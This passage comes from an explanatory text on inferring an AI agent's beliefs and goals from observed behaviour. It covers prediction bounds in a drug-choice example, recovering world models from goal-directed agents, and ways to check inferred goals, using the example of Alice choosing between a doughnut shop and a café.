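3. The AI may therefore believe that B's overall advantage is anywhere from −0.4 to +0.8, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

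We can predict the AI's choice if the new situation was common enough in the old environment. Suppose 90% of patients already had good blood pressure, and that B cured 80% of them and A 30%. Those patients give B an advantage of 0.45, and the other 10% can change it by at most 0.1. So the AI must believe that B is better by at least 0.35, and will choose it.

Bellot and colleagues extend the method to less ideal agents. If an AI notices a difference between two options only when it is larger than some threshold, the prediction holds only if the guaranteed advantage exceeds that threshold. In the example with 90% of patients, the prediction still holds for any threshold below 0.35. Errors in the AI's beliefs widen the range, and observing the AI in more environments narrows it. If the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, its past behaviour doesn't rule anything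 out.

Some of an AI's beliefs stay hidden however long an observer watches it. For example, one definition of fairness depends on whether the AI thinks a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. Bellot and colleagues proved that an observer can never establish this from behaviour alone.

These limits allow for every set of beliefs that fits the records, including medically absurd ones. A doctor who knows how the second drug works could rule out many of them. As with goals, the observer can infer more by adding knowledge of the domain.

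He can also learn more by giving the agent many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent's behaviour and goals together determine an approximate model of its environment, if the agent can achieve long sequences of goals. They don't assume that the agent is rational, only that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If the true probability of some event is P and the agent can handle sequences of n goals, the error in the recovered probability is at most

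√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The observer offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and sees which one it pursues. For example, the agent could press a button 50 times and try to get either at most 20 green lights or more than 20. By varying this threshold and noting where the agent switches goals, the observer can estimate the chance of a green light. If the event has a probability of 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent would, the error in the estimate is at most 0.14 for sequences of 51 goals and 0.07 for sequences of 201.

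This is compatible with the medical example, because Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can see everything relevant about its environment, whereas the patients differ in ways nobody has recorded. The recovered model also describes the environment where the agent is competent, which may not be the one it enters next.

### Checking an inferred goal

Designers usually test a model on behaviour they did not use to fit it. This test can be misleading for inferred goals. One version of Shah and colleagues' program learned the planner and the goals together, without starting from a nearly optimal planner. After watching a rational agent, it predicted 72% of the agent's moves in mazes with new walls, more than any other method. But an assistant pursuing the program's inferred goals would have collected only 3% of the available reward. The exact planner recovered the best goals, worth 98%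 of the reward, but predicted only 26% of the moves. This is partly because several moves are often equally good, so a program can infer the right goal and still predict the wrong move.

A better test includes some situations where the designer already knows the goal. A delivery firm could run its program on trips for which it has the drivers' instructions and check whether the program infers the right destinations. This still assumes that drivers plan the same way on their other trips.

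The designer should also fit several planners and look for situations in which their predictions differ. Alice may have gone to the doughnut shop because she was tempted, or because she prefers doughnuts and didn't know about the nearer branch. Seeing her take the same walk again under the same conditions may not show which explanation is right. But if an app lets her order lunch the evening before, we would expect her to choose the café if temptation was the cause, but not if she prefers doughnuts. Telling her about the nearer branch is another test, since she would start going there if she had wanted doughnuts all along.

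Finally, the designer can vary the strength of the assumed bias. Evans and colleagues' formula divides a reward by 1 + k × delay, where k is the strength of discounting. With doughnuts worth 10 and the distances used earlier, a naive Alice sets out for the café and gives in on the way only if the café's value lies in these ranges:

| Assumed k | Possible value of the café |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.3 to 15 |
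| 1 | 14 to 20 |
| 3 | 14.6 to 40 |

If k is 0.25 or less, no value explains her walk. For every larger k, she prefers the café, which is enough information for an app that only has to recommend one of the two places. Working out whether the café is worth a long detour requires an estimate of k, because the café could be worth a third more than the doughnuts or four times as much. If she didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop, the café may be worth less than 10 to her. Until there is evidence against that explanation, the app should show her both options the evening before and let her choose.
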